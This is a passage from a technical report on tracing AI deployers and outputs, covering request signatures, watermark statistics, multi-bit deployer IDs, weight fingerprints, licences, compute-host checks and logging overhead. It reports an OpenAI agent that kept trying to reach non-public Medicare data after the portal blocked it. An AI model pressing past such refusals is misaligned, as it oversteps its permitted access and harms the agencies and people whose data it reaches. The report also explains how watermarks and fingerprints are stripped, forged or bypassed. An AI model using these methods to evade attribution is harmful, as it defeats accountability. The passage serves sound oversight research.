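| Time from access to notice | 9 days | 83 days |

OpenAI took up to 54 of the 83 days to find the incident, and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. An ID could not have shortened those 29 days, since OpenAI already knew whose agent it was and which website was involved. The e-mail went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. It took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, reported that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister,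 criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also look at why government systems had not detected the access.

Signed requests would have been more likely to work here than at Hugging Face. The agent was doing research on public websites, so it was probably using an internet route OpenAI had approved, where a gateway could have signed its requests. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it moved on to Medicare. If both websites had logged the same session identifier, investigators could have matched the two attempts by searching for it. They could have run the same search at the two state agencies whose websites OpenAI's agents may also have affected.

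A signature might even have brought the incident to light in June. Albanese said that the portal had blocked the agent and that it "didn't accept no for an answer". A website that counts refusals for each signed visitor could cut off an agent that keeps trying, then report it to the operator named in the signature. Chan and colleagues describe a similar scenario, in which several services report a malfunctioning agent to its deployer under the same ID. Reporting this way works only if the website checks signatures and somebody at the deployer reads the reports.

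## Watermarks that name a deployer

A watermark in the choice of words, unlike a signed manifest, stays with a text that someone copies into an e-mail. Watermarks already work well for showing that a particular system wrote a long text. Identifying one deployer among thousands takes more text, and a mistake could put the blame on an innocent company.

### How serving software marks text

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described the method that most later schemes build on. The software repeats four steps for every token:

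1. It combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. It uses the random numbers to put a fixed share of the vocabulary, such as half, on a "green list".
3. It adds a small constant, δ, to the model's score for each green token.
4. It draws the next token as usual.

The green list changes with the previous token, so the text doesn't overuse any particular word. With δ = 2, each green token becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to the others. If "warm" and "mild" are equally likely and only "mild" is green, the chance of "mild" rises from 50% to 88%. But if the model gives "Obama" a 99.9% chance after "Barack", the chance of a green alternative rises only from 0.1% to about 0.7%, so the watermark rarely causes a wrong word.

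To check a text, a detector with the key rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model. It then computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where *g* is the number of green tokens in the text, *T* is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. An unmarked text should have about γT green tokens by chance, and the bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation of that number. A high z means that the text has more green tokens than chance would easily explain.

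In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, chance alone would give about 100 green tokens. If the detector counts 130, z is 30 / √50, or about 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

That figure comes from a bell-curve approximation. An exact count gives about 1 in 75,000. Repetition in the text can cause a much larger error. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) ran a million tests on unmarked Wikipedia texts for each version of the watermark, and false alarms were far more common than the z-test predicted. One article about a genus of insects repeated the same few tokens so often that, according to the test, an unmarked text had only a 1 in 10²¹ chance of scoring as high. Counting each repeated sequence once and using an exact test brought the false alarms almost completely into line with the predictions.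 The calculations below assume that a detector does both.

### Searching 100,000 keys

The simplest way to name a deployer is to give each one its own watermark key. An investigator with an unattributed text then tries every key and looks for a match.

With 100,000 deployers, the investigator runs 100,000 tests, one per key. If each test has a 1 in 90,000 chance of a false match, a 200-token text that none of the deployers produced will match about 1.1 keys on average. The chance of at least one false match is about two in three, calculated as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*, where *p* is the chance of a false match for one key and *M* is the number of keys.

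Choosing the key with the highest score doesn't solve this. Even if one of the deployers produced the text, with 65% of its tokens green on average, that deployer's key would rank first only about half the time, because the highest score among the other 99,999 keys would typically be about as high by chance.

Longer texts make a match much more reliable. If 65% of a text's T tokens are green, z equals 0.3 × √T, and the chance of a false match falls very quickly as z rises.

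| Tokens | z at 65% green | Chance of a false match for one key | Expected false matches with 100,000 keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 1 in 740 | 135 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 | 1.1 |
| 300 | 5.2 | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 |
| 400 | 6.0 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001 |

A match is strong evidence at 400 tokens, or roughly 300 English words, but many fraudulent e-mails are shorter than that. About half of marked texts would score below the average in the table, so an investigator who wants to detect most of them needs somewhat longer texts or a lower threshold.

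The number of false matches grows with the number of texts checked as well as the number of keys. A social network that checked a million human-written posts of 400 tokens each against all 100,000 keys would still get about 100 false matches. An investigator checking one suspicious e-mail is much less likely to get a false match than a company that scans everything.

Fu and Russell (2025) show in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* that the same problem affects plain AI detection. If a detector labels a text AI-generated whenever any user's key matches, adding users makes it flag more human writing. They propose using some tokens for a common mark and the rest for the user's own mark. The detector tests for the common mark first, which takes one test regardless of the number of users. This protects human writers but leaves fewer tokens for telling users apart. If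 the users were independent deployers, each would also need the common key, and any of them could leak it.

### Writing a deployer's number into the text

The software could write a deployer number into the text instead of giving each deployer a key. Researchers call this a multi-bit watermark. For 100,000 deployers, the number needs 17 bits, because 16 bits allow only 65,536 different numbers and 17 allow 131,072.

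A simple version assigns each token position to one of the 17 bits. The software favours green tokens where the bit is 1 and the other tokens where it is 0. The detector takes a majority vote for each bit, but a 200-token text gives each bit only about 12 votes. If 65% of the tokens follow the mark, the detector gets any one bit right about 85% of the time, but all 17 only about 6% of the time.

One wrong bit can be enough to identify a different deployer. For this reason, *ArcMark* (2026) reports how often its detector recovers the whole message, while many papers report the share of correct bits. That share can make a detector look much more reliable than it is. With 99% of bits correct, a 17-bit number is still wrong about one time in six.

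According to *HiMark* (2026), schemes that split the bits among tokens have little evidence for each bit, while schemes that use every token for the whole message have more evidence but require the detector to try every possible message. Each extra bit doubles the number of messages to try. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) also calls this search infeasible for long messages. It is still practical for 17 bits, which take 131,072 tries per text, but 32 bits would take over four billion.

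*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems. For every token in the vocabulary, the software generates one random 0 or 1 per bit of the message, then favours tokens whose values match most of the message. Each chosen token is therefore weak evidence about all the bits, and the detector needs only a majority vote to recover each one. One version also tracks which bits are coming out wrong and favours tokens that would correct them. In tests against eight other schemes on answers of 250 to 350 tokens, it recovered the most complete messages at 32 and 64 bits.

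Results have improved quickly. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering 89.8% of 32-bit messages from 200 tokens, against 20.8% for *BiMark* (2025). *MC²Mark* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) claims nearly perfect accuracy for short messages and a lead of almost 30% over the next best scheme for long ones. Each team reports that its own scheme performs best, so the exact rankings deserve some caution, but the general improvement seems real.

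Most of these tests don't show how often a detector would wrongly link unmarked text to a deployer. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations mostly used texts that the researchers knew were marked. A simple detector produces a deployer number from any text, even one written by a person. The software can guard against this by adding check bits, which the detector recomputes from the rest of the message. A 32-bit message has room for a 17-bit deployer number and 15 check bits, and an unmarked text would then pass the check only about once in 33,000 tries. That chance doesn't grow with the number of deployers, as it would if the detector had to search 100,000 keys.

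Editing is still a serious weakness. Gloaguen and colleagues found that after light editing almost no complete 32-bit message survived in any of the schemes they tested, including their own. Park and colleagues report that most of their 16-bit messages survived light word substitution. The shorter messages probably explain part of the difference. Leaving out check bits would shorten the message, so a deployer number might survive some editing, but nobody could then be confident that it was genuine.

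Several users might also combine their outputs to confuse the detector. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) formally defines tracing and requires it to work even when a limited number of users work together.

### What marking costs in quality and speed

In the largest published trial, described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), Dathathri, See and colleagues tested SynthID-Text, a watermark from Google DeepMind, on about 20 million responses from the Gemini chatbot. Half of the responses had the watermark.

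SynthID-Text picks each token through a knockout tournament instead of adding a constant to the model's scores. It draws candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities and pairs them off, and random scores derived from the key decide each match. In the version Google used, each token's probability, averaged over all possible keys, is the same as it would be without the watermark.

Users could rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Thumbs-up rates for marked and unmarked answers differed by 0.01% and thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, both well within what chance would produce. Google then started marking Gemini's answers routinely. On a smaller model, the tournament increased the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%. This is strong evidence that a watermark can add little delay and go unnoticed by users. But the mark in the trial shows only that Gemini wrote the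 text, so the trial provides little evidence of how naming one deployer among many would affect speed or quality.

Green-list marks involve a more direct trade-off, which Ceppi and Sanchez (2026) measured in *Flip, Don't Shuffle* on an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used perplexity, which measures how badly another model predicts the text, so lower is better. Unmarked text scored about 5.4. The table gives their results for the original method with half the vocabulary green.

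| δ | Average z | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 11.8 | 6.6 |

Raising δ from 2 to 5 nearly doubles z but quadruples the loss of quality. Using a much stronger watermark to make up for short texts would therefore make their quality much worse.

Ceppi and Sanchez work at the European Commission's research centre and cite new laws on marking AI output as one motive for their work. They also made the method faster. The original shuffles the whole vocabulary, about 152,000 entries in their test model, for every token. Their version makes a separate random decision about each entry, which a GPU can do for all entries at once. It added less than 1% to generation time, compared with 0.6 to 4.4% for SynthID-Text.

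A version of the original method that resists editing better made generation take nearly ten times as long when handling 16 requests at a time. Dathathri and colleagues measured a slowdown of only 0.28% for a simpler version, so the delay comes from particular implementations. None of these figures includes the time needed to encode a deployer number.

### Code, facts and commands

Watermarking requires a choice between tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a line of code that adds up the numbers in a list. Once a programmer or a model has written the first few characters, the rest is nearly fixed. Researchers call such text low-entropy. Marking it strongly will break the code, while marking it gently will leave hardly any more green tokens than expected by chance.

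Watermarks have an uneven effect on whether generated code works. Fernandez and colleagues gave programming problems to three sizes of LLaMA, an open model from 2023. With a green-list mark, the 7-billion-parameter version solved 9.8% of one set, down from 12.8% without it. The 30-billion version improved slightly, from 20.1% to 20.7%. On a second set, all three sizes did a little worse. A different method, which leaves the average probabilities unchanged, made almost no difference.

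Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) says the mark is also less effective on factual answers because there is less room to vary the wording. Answers to simple questions, like Intel's "Blue.", are too short to carry a mark.

Newer models may be harder to watermark. Dathathri and colleagues note that next-token predictions tend to be less varied in larger models, and that training on human feedback can reduce the variety further. In the 2023 tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a model with 1.3 billion parameters produced about 160 green tokens out of 200 at δ = 2. That gives a z-score of about 8.4, easily high enough to search 100,000 keys. Assuming the same rate for a current model would be risky, especially for one that writes code.

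This is a particular limitation for AI agents, because many of the texts that cause trouble are commands to other software, such as web page requests or database queries, which leave little choice of wording. The website that receives a request also usually doesn't receive the model's text. Watermarks are much better suited to tracing long essays, reports and articles than to tracing an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.

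### What serving packages offer

None of the packages compared earlier is known to watermark text by default. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models from Python, comes closest to built-in support. It has included SynthID Text since version 4.46.0, released in October 2024, but watermarks an answer only if the calling program supplies a watermark configuration.

Hugging Face recommends training a detector for each configuration on at least 10,000 examples. Models that use the same tokenizer can share a configuration and a detector, but then they share a watermark. If 100,000 deployers each had their own configuration, somebody would have to train 100,000 detectors or use the simple average score from DeepMind's paper, which needs no training.

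Google describes SynthID Text as a logits processor, a kind of add-on that vLLM accepts, but Ceppi and Sanchez found no version that works with vLLM. In August 2026, they released their own watermark as a package called *vllm-sbw*. A deployer installs it separately and turns it on with a start-up option.

The package's watermarking setup is convenient for research but unsuitable for identifying a deployer. Its default key is printed in its public instructions, so all deployers who keep that key have the same mark. Each request also carries its own watermark settings, so a caller can set the strength to zero and get an unmarked answer unless the deployer adds a gateway that removes the setting.

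vLLM's design would allow something stricter. According to NVIDIA's *Logits Processing*, vLLM loads a custom processor once, when the engine starts, and calls it for every batch of requests. A processor with a fixed key and strength could therefore mark every answer whatever the caller asked for. The deployer could still start the server without it, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing watermarks on open models is difficult. Some researchers have tried to train the mark into the model's weights instead.

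### Forged marks

With the usual kinds of watermark, anyone who can check a mark can also forge it. The detector needs the secret key to rebuild the green lists, and a forger with the same key can write text full of green tokens. Digital signatures don't have this problem, because the public key that verifies a signature can't create one. Ceppi and Sanchez list publicly verifiable watermarks as future work.

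This makes it hard to decide who should hold the keys. If each deployer has its own key, an investigator's office that can search for all 100,000 deployers' watermarks can also forge any of them, and so can anyone who breaks into the office. If all deployers share one key and differ only in their numbers, a dishonest deployer can use the key in its copy of the serving software to embed another deployer's number. For self-hosted models, separate keys are safer, even though they bring back the problem of false matches.

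An attacker may not need to steal a key to forge a mark. Hugging Face warns that others may be able to copy a mark if its configuration isn't private, and Ceppi and Sanchez cite research in which attackers learned a watermark by studying a model's answers. Ceppi and Sanchez did not test their own scheme against forgery. The survey *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) cites a forgery attack that trains a second model on marked text, and a proposed defence that chooses among several keys at random. The same kind of training could lead to a false accusation without any attack, if a company trained its model on another deployer's marked answers and the model picked up the pattern.

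The easiest way to implicate a deployer is to hijack its server, because the output then has the deployer's genuine mark. Somebody could also change the meaning of genuine output after it leaves the server, for example by altering a dose in a paragraph of medical advice or removing the word "not". The mark could still be readable, because a watermark has to survive small edits to be useful. A digital signature over the text would fail verification after the same change.

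A watermark, like an ID, is not conclusive evidence. In the fraudulent e-mail case, a match would give the investigator a reason to ask a particular deployer for its log. If the log contains the same text from shortly before 14:05, and outsiders received the log's Merkle root at the time, the match and the log together are strong evidence that the deployer's server produced the text. If the log has no such entry, the match could be false or forged, or the deployer could have left the request out of the log.

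## When the operator controls the software

The main technical objection to building identification, logging and output marking into serving software is that a deployer running its own copy of a model can remove the code for them. This objection holds only if the deployer has a usable copy of the weights and can edit the code that runs them. In that case, nothing in the code can force the deployer to identify itself, keep a log or mark its outputs.

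*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) explains that ordinary watermarking software changes the token probabilities after the model has computed them, so someone who has the weights can use the original probabilities instead. That person can also skip identity checks and log entries, because the model can answer without either.

The objection that an operator can remove identification, logging and attribution holds only if the operator can edit the serving software and still run the model afterward. A company that buys access to Claude can't edit Anthropic's software. Where a developer releases the decryption key for the weights only after attestation, a server running edited software doesn't receive the key. Both conditions hold for weights that anyone can download.

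### A default watermark on images

Stable Diffusion, an image model whose developers published its weights in August 2022, is an early example. The sample program that came with it put an invisible watermark in every picture by default. The watermark contained the model's name, so it could show that Stable Diffusion had made a picture but not who had run the model.

The program added the watermark after the model had produced the picture, and the weights contained no mark. People soon wrote other programs for the same weights, and pictures from any that lacked the watermarking step were unmarked, even if the user wasn't trying to avoid the watermark. Similarly, a hook in vLLM has no effect when someone runs the same model in llama.cpp.

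Removing a hook also takes skill only once, because the person who does it can share the result. People already share modified models on a large scale. Gloaguen and colleagues cite almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face, with over 200 million downloads.

### What removal does not show

The objection is right that a hook can't compel an unwilling deployer, but it doesn't establish how many deployers would bother to remove one. Some deployers lost their records when vLLM stopped logging requests by default, so logging by default would presumably give records to many who had never thought about them.

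People change defaults that get in their way, as the exposed Ollama servers show. They might also turn off a log that filled the disk, but they would probably leave it on if they never noticed it.

Sometimes the person misusing a server also doesn't control its code. A stranger who finds an open Ollama server can replace the model, but can't change the program without breaking into the machine. A log built into the program would still record the stranger's requests.

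Deployers may want to keep a hook if removing it would lose them some benefit. Chan and colleagues accept that users can avoid IDs by running their own agents, but suggest that a telephone company could require an ID before giving an agent access to its network. Other services could limit how often agents without an ID send requests, or let agents with an ID skip the tests that websites use to keep bots out.

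None of this does much against people who set up a server to misuse it, since they have the most reason to remove a hook. The value of a default therefore depends on how much harm comes from careless deployers and hijacked servers, for which there seem to be no good figures.

### Fingerprints for each licensee

A developer can instead put a mark in the weights, so that it works with any serving software. One kind of mark, a model fingerprint, makes the marked copy give a distinctive answer to a secret question.

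In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) insert fingerprints by training the model on pairs of questions and answers. The questions are ordinary English, so a deployer can't easily recognise and block them. Each answer is a plausible but unlikely word. To choose it, they skip the most likely next words, which together account for 80% of the probability, and pick at random from the next three. The original model gives such an answer about 1.4% of the time on average.

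Researchers put 24,576 fingerprints into a model with 8 billion parameters without a significant drop in its performance, while earlier methods could add a few hundred at most. Those fingerprints were all in one copy of the model, so the figure is not the number of copies a developer can tell apart. The test of tracing individual copies used 2,048 of them.

To make copies traceable, the developer gives each one a random selection of fingerprints from a common pool. With a pool of 2,048 and a 24.3% chance of including each fingerprint, a copy has about 498 of them and shares about 121 with any other copy. A developer who asks a suspicious service all 2,048 questions should therefore get about 498 matches for the copy it is running and about 121 for each of the others.

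The overlap helps against licensees who pool their copies to find and hide the fingerprints, because they can't spot a fingerprint that all of them have. In simulations with three such licensees, the method almost always identified at least one when the pool had more than 2,048 fingerprints. In theory, the pool needs to grow in proportion to

2^K × K^(K+1) × log(N/δ)

where *K* is the number of licensees working together, *N* is the number of copies and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With δ at 1%, going from 2,048 copies to 100,000 would take only about a third more fingerprints. Going from three conspirators to four would take about 25 times as many. The formula is an upper limit, so the real requirement may be lower.

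Over 60% of 8,192 fingerprints survived further training of the marked model on ordinary instructions. A copy that lost 40% of its 498 fingerprints would still give about 299 matches, compared with 73 for an unrelated copy.

Later results are less encouraging. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) tested several kinds of further training and reports a fingerprint that survived them all, while neither of two older methods survived them all. One of the older methods, abbreviated "SF", appears to be that of Nasery and colleagues. If so, the 60% figure may depend heavily on the training used. Deliberate attacks are a bigger problem. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) acted as a malicious host and completely bypassed ten recent schemes while keeping the models useful.

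Even a fingerprint that survives doesn't help trace the fraudulent e-mail, because ordinary output doesn't contain the fingerprint. To test for it, the investigator must already suspect a particular service and be able to send it questions, which rules out a company's internal chatbot. Testing can also reveal the question to the deployer, who can then block it, so the developer may be able to use each fingerprint only once.

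Fingerprints for image models are more useful for tracing outputs, because a detector can read them from any picture a fingerprinted model makes. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the developer produce a new copy for each user without retraining. The detector reads the fingerprint with over 99.5% accuracy. With earlier methods, users who combined their copies could get a working model with no registered fingerprint, or one that pointed to somebody innocent. Fei and colleagues design the copies so that combining them ruins the pictures. Combining two copies raised the score from 23 to 79 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better.

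### Watermarks trained into the model

For text, a developer can change the weights so that the model favours certain tokens. Its ordinary answers then contain a watermark, whatever software runs it. The watermark is hard to keep when people modify the model, as they routinely do.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested four existing watermarking methods and a variant of their own on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Most of the watermarks survived compression to 4 bits almost unchanged, but none survived further training of the whole model on web text. Training the watermark into a small model for longer, on about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million, raised detection after heavy further training from 47% to around 60%.

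Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, change only the last layer of the model, which turns its internal state into a score for each token. The change favours a "green list" of tokens, as in the watermarks that serving software adds, but the list depends on the meaning of the preceding text. A paraphrase therefore tends to keep part of the watermark. When another model paraphrased the marked texts, the detector still recognised 91% of those from Llama 2 and 79% of those from another open model, Mistral. For each text, it computes

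score = average over all tokens of log(probability in the marked model / probability in the original model)

A high score means the marked model would be more likely than the original model to write the text. But the usual score of an unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it, so a match has no fixed chance of error. This is a serious weakness if the match is used in an accusation.

In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) trained a green-list watermark into a version of Llama 3.1, then trained the model further on subjects such as mathematics or German.

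| Test | Further training | Texts detected before | Texts detected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, five watermarks, 5% false alarms | Web text | 81–99% | 9–48% |
| Scharff and colleagues, 1% false alarms | One subject or language | About 98% | 15–25% in that subject, 28–40% elsewhere |
| Bakshi and colleagues, 1% false alarms | Following instructions | Nearly 100% | 100% of news texts, 70% of answers to instructions |

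The best result is for news texts, but people mostly give chatbots instructions. The tests also used different models, watermarks and amounts of training, so the figures don't prove that watermarks improved from 2025 to 2026.

Deployers also merge models, combining the weights of two or more into one. Hugging Face has over 40,000 merged models, and merging can remove a watermark by accident. Scharff and colleagues simulate a merge at every step while training the watermark into a model. For one common kind of merge, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. The training took about six hours on eight GPUs for a model with 8 billion parameters, which a developer could easily afford.

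Even a perfectly durable watermark in published weights wouldn't identify the deployer. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that developers generally release one fixed version of an open model, so everyone who downloads it gets the same mark. A library such as Hugging Face could in principle give each account a copy with a different mark. But if an account holder reposted their copy, everyone who downloaded it would get that account's mark, and investigators could then blame the account holder for other people's outputs.

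### Licence terms

A developer could require anyone using its weights to register, keep logs or leave a hook in place. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, requires products built on the model to display "Built with Llama". The public can therefore see which model a product uses. The licence also requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released to get separate permission from Meta, a condition that makes only a few very large companies identify themselves to Meta.

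The current licences for serving software let deployers remove hooks. vLLM and Ollama both use standard open-source licences, which allow anyone to change the code and distribute the modified version. The maintainers could choose stricter terms for new versions, but deployers could keep using the old ones.

A licence doesn't reveal who is breaking it, so the developer has to find out some other way, and fingerprints can provide evidence. Suppose a developer asks a service 100 fingerprint questions and gets 60 of the expected answers. Nasery and colleagues choose each answer at random from three candidates, so an unrelated model should match at most a third of the time. They give an upper limit on the chance of a false match:

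exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

With *M* = 100 questions, *m* = 60 matches and *k* = 3 candidates, the limit is about 1 in 1.5 million.

This would be good evidence that the service runs the developer's model, but the developer would still need to know who owns the service and find a court that can hear the case. That is realistic when the owner is a company with an office and paying customers, but hardly so for thousands of small servers around the world. The developer must also want to enforce its licence terms, and one that gives its model away may have little reason to pay for lawsuits.

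### Checks by the compute host

A deployer who rents GPUs can change all the software on them, but not the host's own customer records. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose that the US government require hosts to verify their customers, much as banks do, and to keep records and report high-risk customers. One advantage over controlling chip sales is that a host can suspend a customer at any time.

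Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, describe other steps hosts could take, including verifying some of what customers use the machines for and acting against those who break the rules. They argue that hosts can do much of this without reading customers' data. Hosts can use information they mostly already have to tell how much computing a job used and whether the customer was training a model or running a finished one. That information doesn't show what people asked the model or what it answered.

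Egan and Heim's scheme is aimed at the development of the most advanced models, with a threshold that exempts smaller customers. Serving an open model takes far less computing power. The machine in vLLM's example usage report had two modest GPUs, and a threshold low enough to include it would cover a huge number of ordinary customers. Hosts could perhaps verify everyone who rents a GPU, but that would be a much broader scheme than Egan and Heim proposed.

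Customer checks would also miss people who use their own hardware. SentinelLABS gives two breakdowns of the exposed Ollama servers:

- By type of network, 56% were on telecom networks, which include home internet providers.
- By a broader grouping, 32% were with the largest cloud companies and another 32% on telecom or home connections.

Checks at the largest cloud companies alone would therefore have reached about a third of these servers. They might have reached a larger share of the important ones, because SentinelLABS found that always-on servers behaved more like cloud services, while those on home connections ran intermittently. But the study covers only exposed Ollama servers, so a vLLM cluster behind a company's gateway would not appear in it.

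The host would enforce the checks under government supervision, but a customer who refused them could move to a host in a country that does not require them. Front companies and resellers would still be a problem, as they are for developers who verify API customers.

### Identification by the chip

The private key that some data-centre chips use for attestation could serve as a permanent identifier, because the deployer can't edit the key as they can edit serving software. But the key identifies only the chip, so somebody would have to keep a register of owners and update it whenever a chip changed hands. For rented machines, the register would lead only to the host, which might rent the same GPU to several customers in a day.

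A chip-based scheme would also have to cover many ordinary computers. According to SentinelLABS, the most common models on the exposed servers had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the compressed formats it observed used 4 bits per parameter. At that precision, such a model's weights take up 4 to 7 GB, which fits in the memory of many laptops. A scheme limited to expensive data-centre chips would miss those machines, and the chips people already own would stay in use for years.

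Manufacturers could build the identifier in, and governments could require them to. But the identifier would matter only if someone could refuse deployers who didn't present it. For example, a developer could withhold a decryption key, or a website could turn away an agent.

| Where the function sits | What it can show | Whom it misses | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint in the weights | Which licensee's copy a service is running | Services closed to outsiders; hosts that defeat the fingerprint | The developer |
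| Watermark in the weights | Which model probably wrote a text | Deployers who train the model further; models already public | The developer, which holds the detector |
| Licence terms | Nothing without other evidence | Deployers whom the developer can't find or sue | The developer, through the courts |
| Compute host | The account holder, and the kind and amount of computing | People with their own hardware; those behind front companies | The host, under government supervision |
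| Chip | Which chip it is and what software it loaded | Older and ordinary chips; owners who never have to present evidence | Whoever can refuse access without the evidence |

### Many deployers, few developers

The exposed servers mostly ran models from the same few developers. Meta's Llama was the most common family, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2, whether SentinelLABS counted observations, servers or days online. SentinelLABS calls this a "governance inversion" because responsibility is spread across thousands of owners, in home networks and server cupboards, while nearly all of them depend on a few model families.

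This is a good reason to ask developers to build whatever they can into a model before release. If Meta trained a durable watermark into its next open model, every server that installed the model would have the watermark without the deployer turning anything on. Many deployers use compressed models, and compression barely weakens most of these watermarks, at least in the formats that researchers have tested.

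The concentration of model supply is a much weaker argument for relying on developers to identify deployers. If tens of thousands of servers run Llama, then learning that Llama wrote a fraudulent e-mail leaves tens of thousands of suspects. The more concentrated the supply is, the less knowing which model was used helps to identify who ran it. Developers can do more to identify deployers when they deal with each one directly and give each a separate copy, but they have no such relationship with people who download published weights.

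The main developers would also have to act together. SentinelLABS found both Llama and Qwen2 on 40,694 servers, so a deployer who objected to a mark in one could use the other. Older, unmarked models would also remain available. Qwen2 and Gemma 2 came out in 2024 and were still among the most common families in scans that ran through much of 2025, although the labels may include later versions. Their developers can't add OpenStamp's watermark to them now, because it works only while the original weights are secret.

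## The cost of building in and of retrofitting

Maintainers can add a function to serving software at any time, whereas a developer can't add a watermark to weights that people have already downloaded. Adding the function usually costs more once other programs depend on the software. Engineering costs cover writing and maintaining the code, and running costs cover the computing time and storage it uses. Compatibility costs arise when a change breaks existing programs. Compliance costs include checking documents, answering deletion requests and responding to court orders.

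### Running costs

Even adding a request ID, one of the smallest possible hooks, once slowed vLLM noticeably. In December 2024, robertgshaw2-redhat (2024) proposed making this step optional to speed up vLLM's API server, and it became an option that is off by default. An earlier version of vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* warned that turning it on could slow a server significantly at high request rates, and recommended adding the ID in a router in front of vLLM instead. Red Hat repeated the warning in its manual for version 3.1.

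The current vLLM guide and Red Hat's manual for version 3.4 no longer include the warning, probably because vLLM's maintainers have rewritten the request ID code to be leaner.

LiteLLM's *Your Middleware Could Be a Bottleneck* measures the effect of a similar rewrite. One hook in LiteLLM's gateway protected a single monitoring page but ran on every request, and 99.9% of the time it only passed the request on. It used a ready-made template that created seven objects and tasks per request. LiteLLM's engineers replaced the template with a direct function call of about 20 lines, then compared the two designs on a test server that only returned "ok". With 1,000 open connections, throughput rose 74%, from about 3,800 to 6,600 requests a second.

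The extra time per request is the difference between the two rates:

1/3,785 s − 1/6,577 s ≈ 0.11 milliseconds

The exchange about the colour of the sky took 646 milliseconds, so the slow version of the hook would have added less than 0.02% to it. A server that handles 100 requests a second would spend about 1% of one processor core on the hook. At 5,000 requests a second, the hook would use more than half a core, which is why the vLLM warning was about high request rates.

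Logging can take longer than passing on a request. LiteLLM's *Latency Overhead Troubleshooting* says that a logging time above 100 milliseconds may mean the requests are too large to log efficiently. vLLM's *Per-Request Metrics* warns of "non-negligible CPU overhead" from timing each request on a busy server, but gives no figure. LiteLLM now lets deployers run audit logs and usage reports separately from the program that handles requests, because a single report can scan millions of rows and delay responses.

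Attestation happens when the server starts and at each renewal, so it adds little overhead to an individual request. The continuing overhead comes from running the GPU in its protected mode, which slows data transfer between the processor and the GPU. In a 2024 benchmark on NVIDIA's H100, Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured a slowdown below 7% for most typical requests and close to zero for large models and long texts.

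| Function | Reported cost | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Inefficient hook on every request | 0.11 ms per request | LiteLLM's test, with no model running |
| Whole gateway | Under 10 ms per request | LiteLLM, about its own product |
| Green-list watermark | Under 1% more generation time | Ceppi and Sanchez, about their own method |
| Hash of the token scores with each answer | 0.3–1.0% of throughput | Guo and colleagues |
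| Protected GPU mode | Usually under 7% | Zhu and colleagues |

Several of these figures come from people with an interest in reporting low overhead, and nobody seems to have measured all the functions running together. Still, given these figures, it is hard to argue that identification and logging would slow the software too much to be built in. A badly written hook can add a lot of overhead, but maintainers can rewrite it.

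Compliance costs are harder to measure because people do most of the work. The payment company Stripe has advertised identity checks at $1.50 each. At that price, checking 100,000 deployers once would cost $150,000, not including the cost of handling appeals, expired documents and front companies.

### Red Hat's access logs

In OpenShift AI 3.4, Red Hat turned off vLLM's access log by default for deployments that spread a model over a cluster. Red Hat's *vLLM arguments reference* explains that frequent health checks had been overloading the infrastructure. Monitoring programs check each server about every 200 milliseconds, and every check adds a line to the log.

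Five calls a second produce 432,000 log lines a day, even on an idle server. Red Hat's concern is that these lines can overwhelm its web console and the systems that collect logs, which in a large cluster receive them from every server at once. Disk space was not the problem, since at roughly 60 bytes a line, a day's lines take up only about 26 MB.

Turning off the log also removed the lines that showed real requests. Deployers can't restore them with an ordinary setting, because Red Hat put the option that disables the log in the command that starts vLLM. They have to replace the whole command, and Red Hat's short replacement leaves out a step that detects fast network hardware. Red Hat suggests turning the log on temporarily to find a fault, which would leave an investigator with long gaps in the record.

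vLLM now has a better solution. A deployer can leave health checks out of the access log and keep everything else, as vLLM's *Logging Configuration* describes. Red Hat recommends this kind of filter for vLLM 0.16 and later. If vLLM had offered it earlier, Red Hat might not have needed to turn off the whole log. The same applies to any built-in audit log: without a filter for routine traffic, the people who run the servers have a good reason to disable it.

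### A renamed option at Scale
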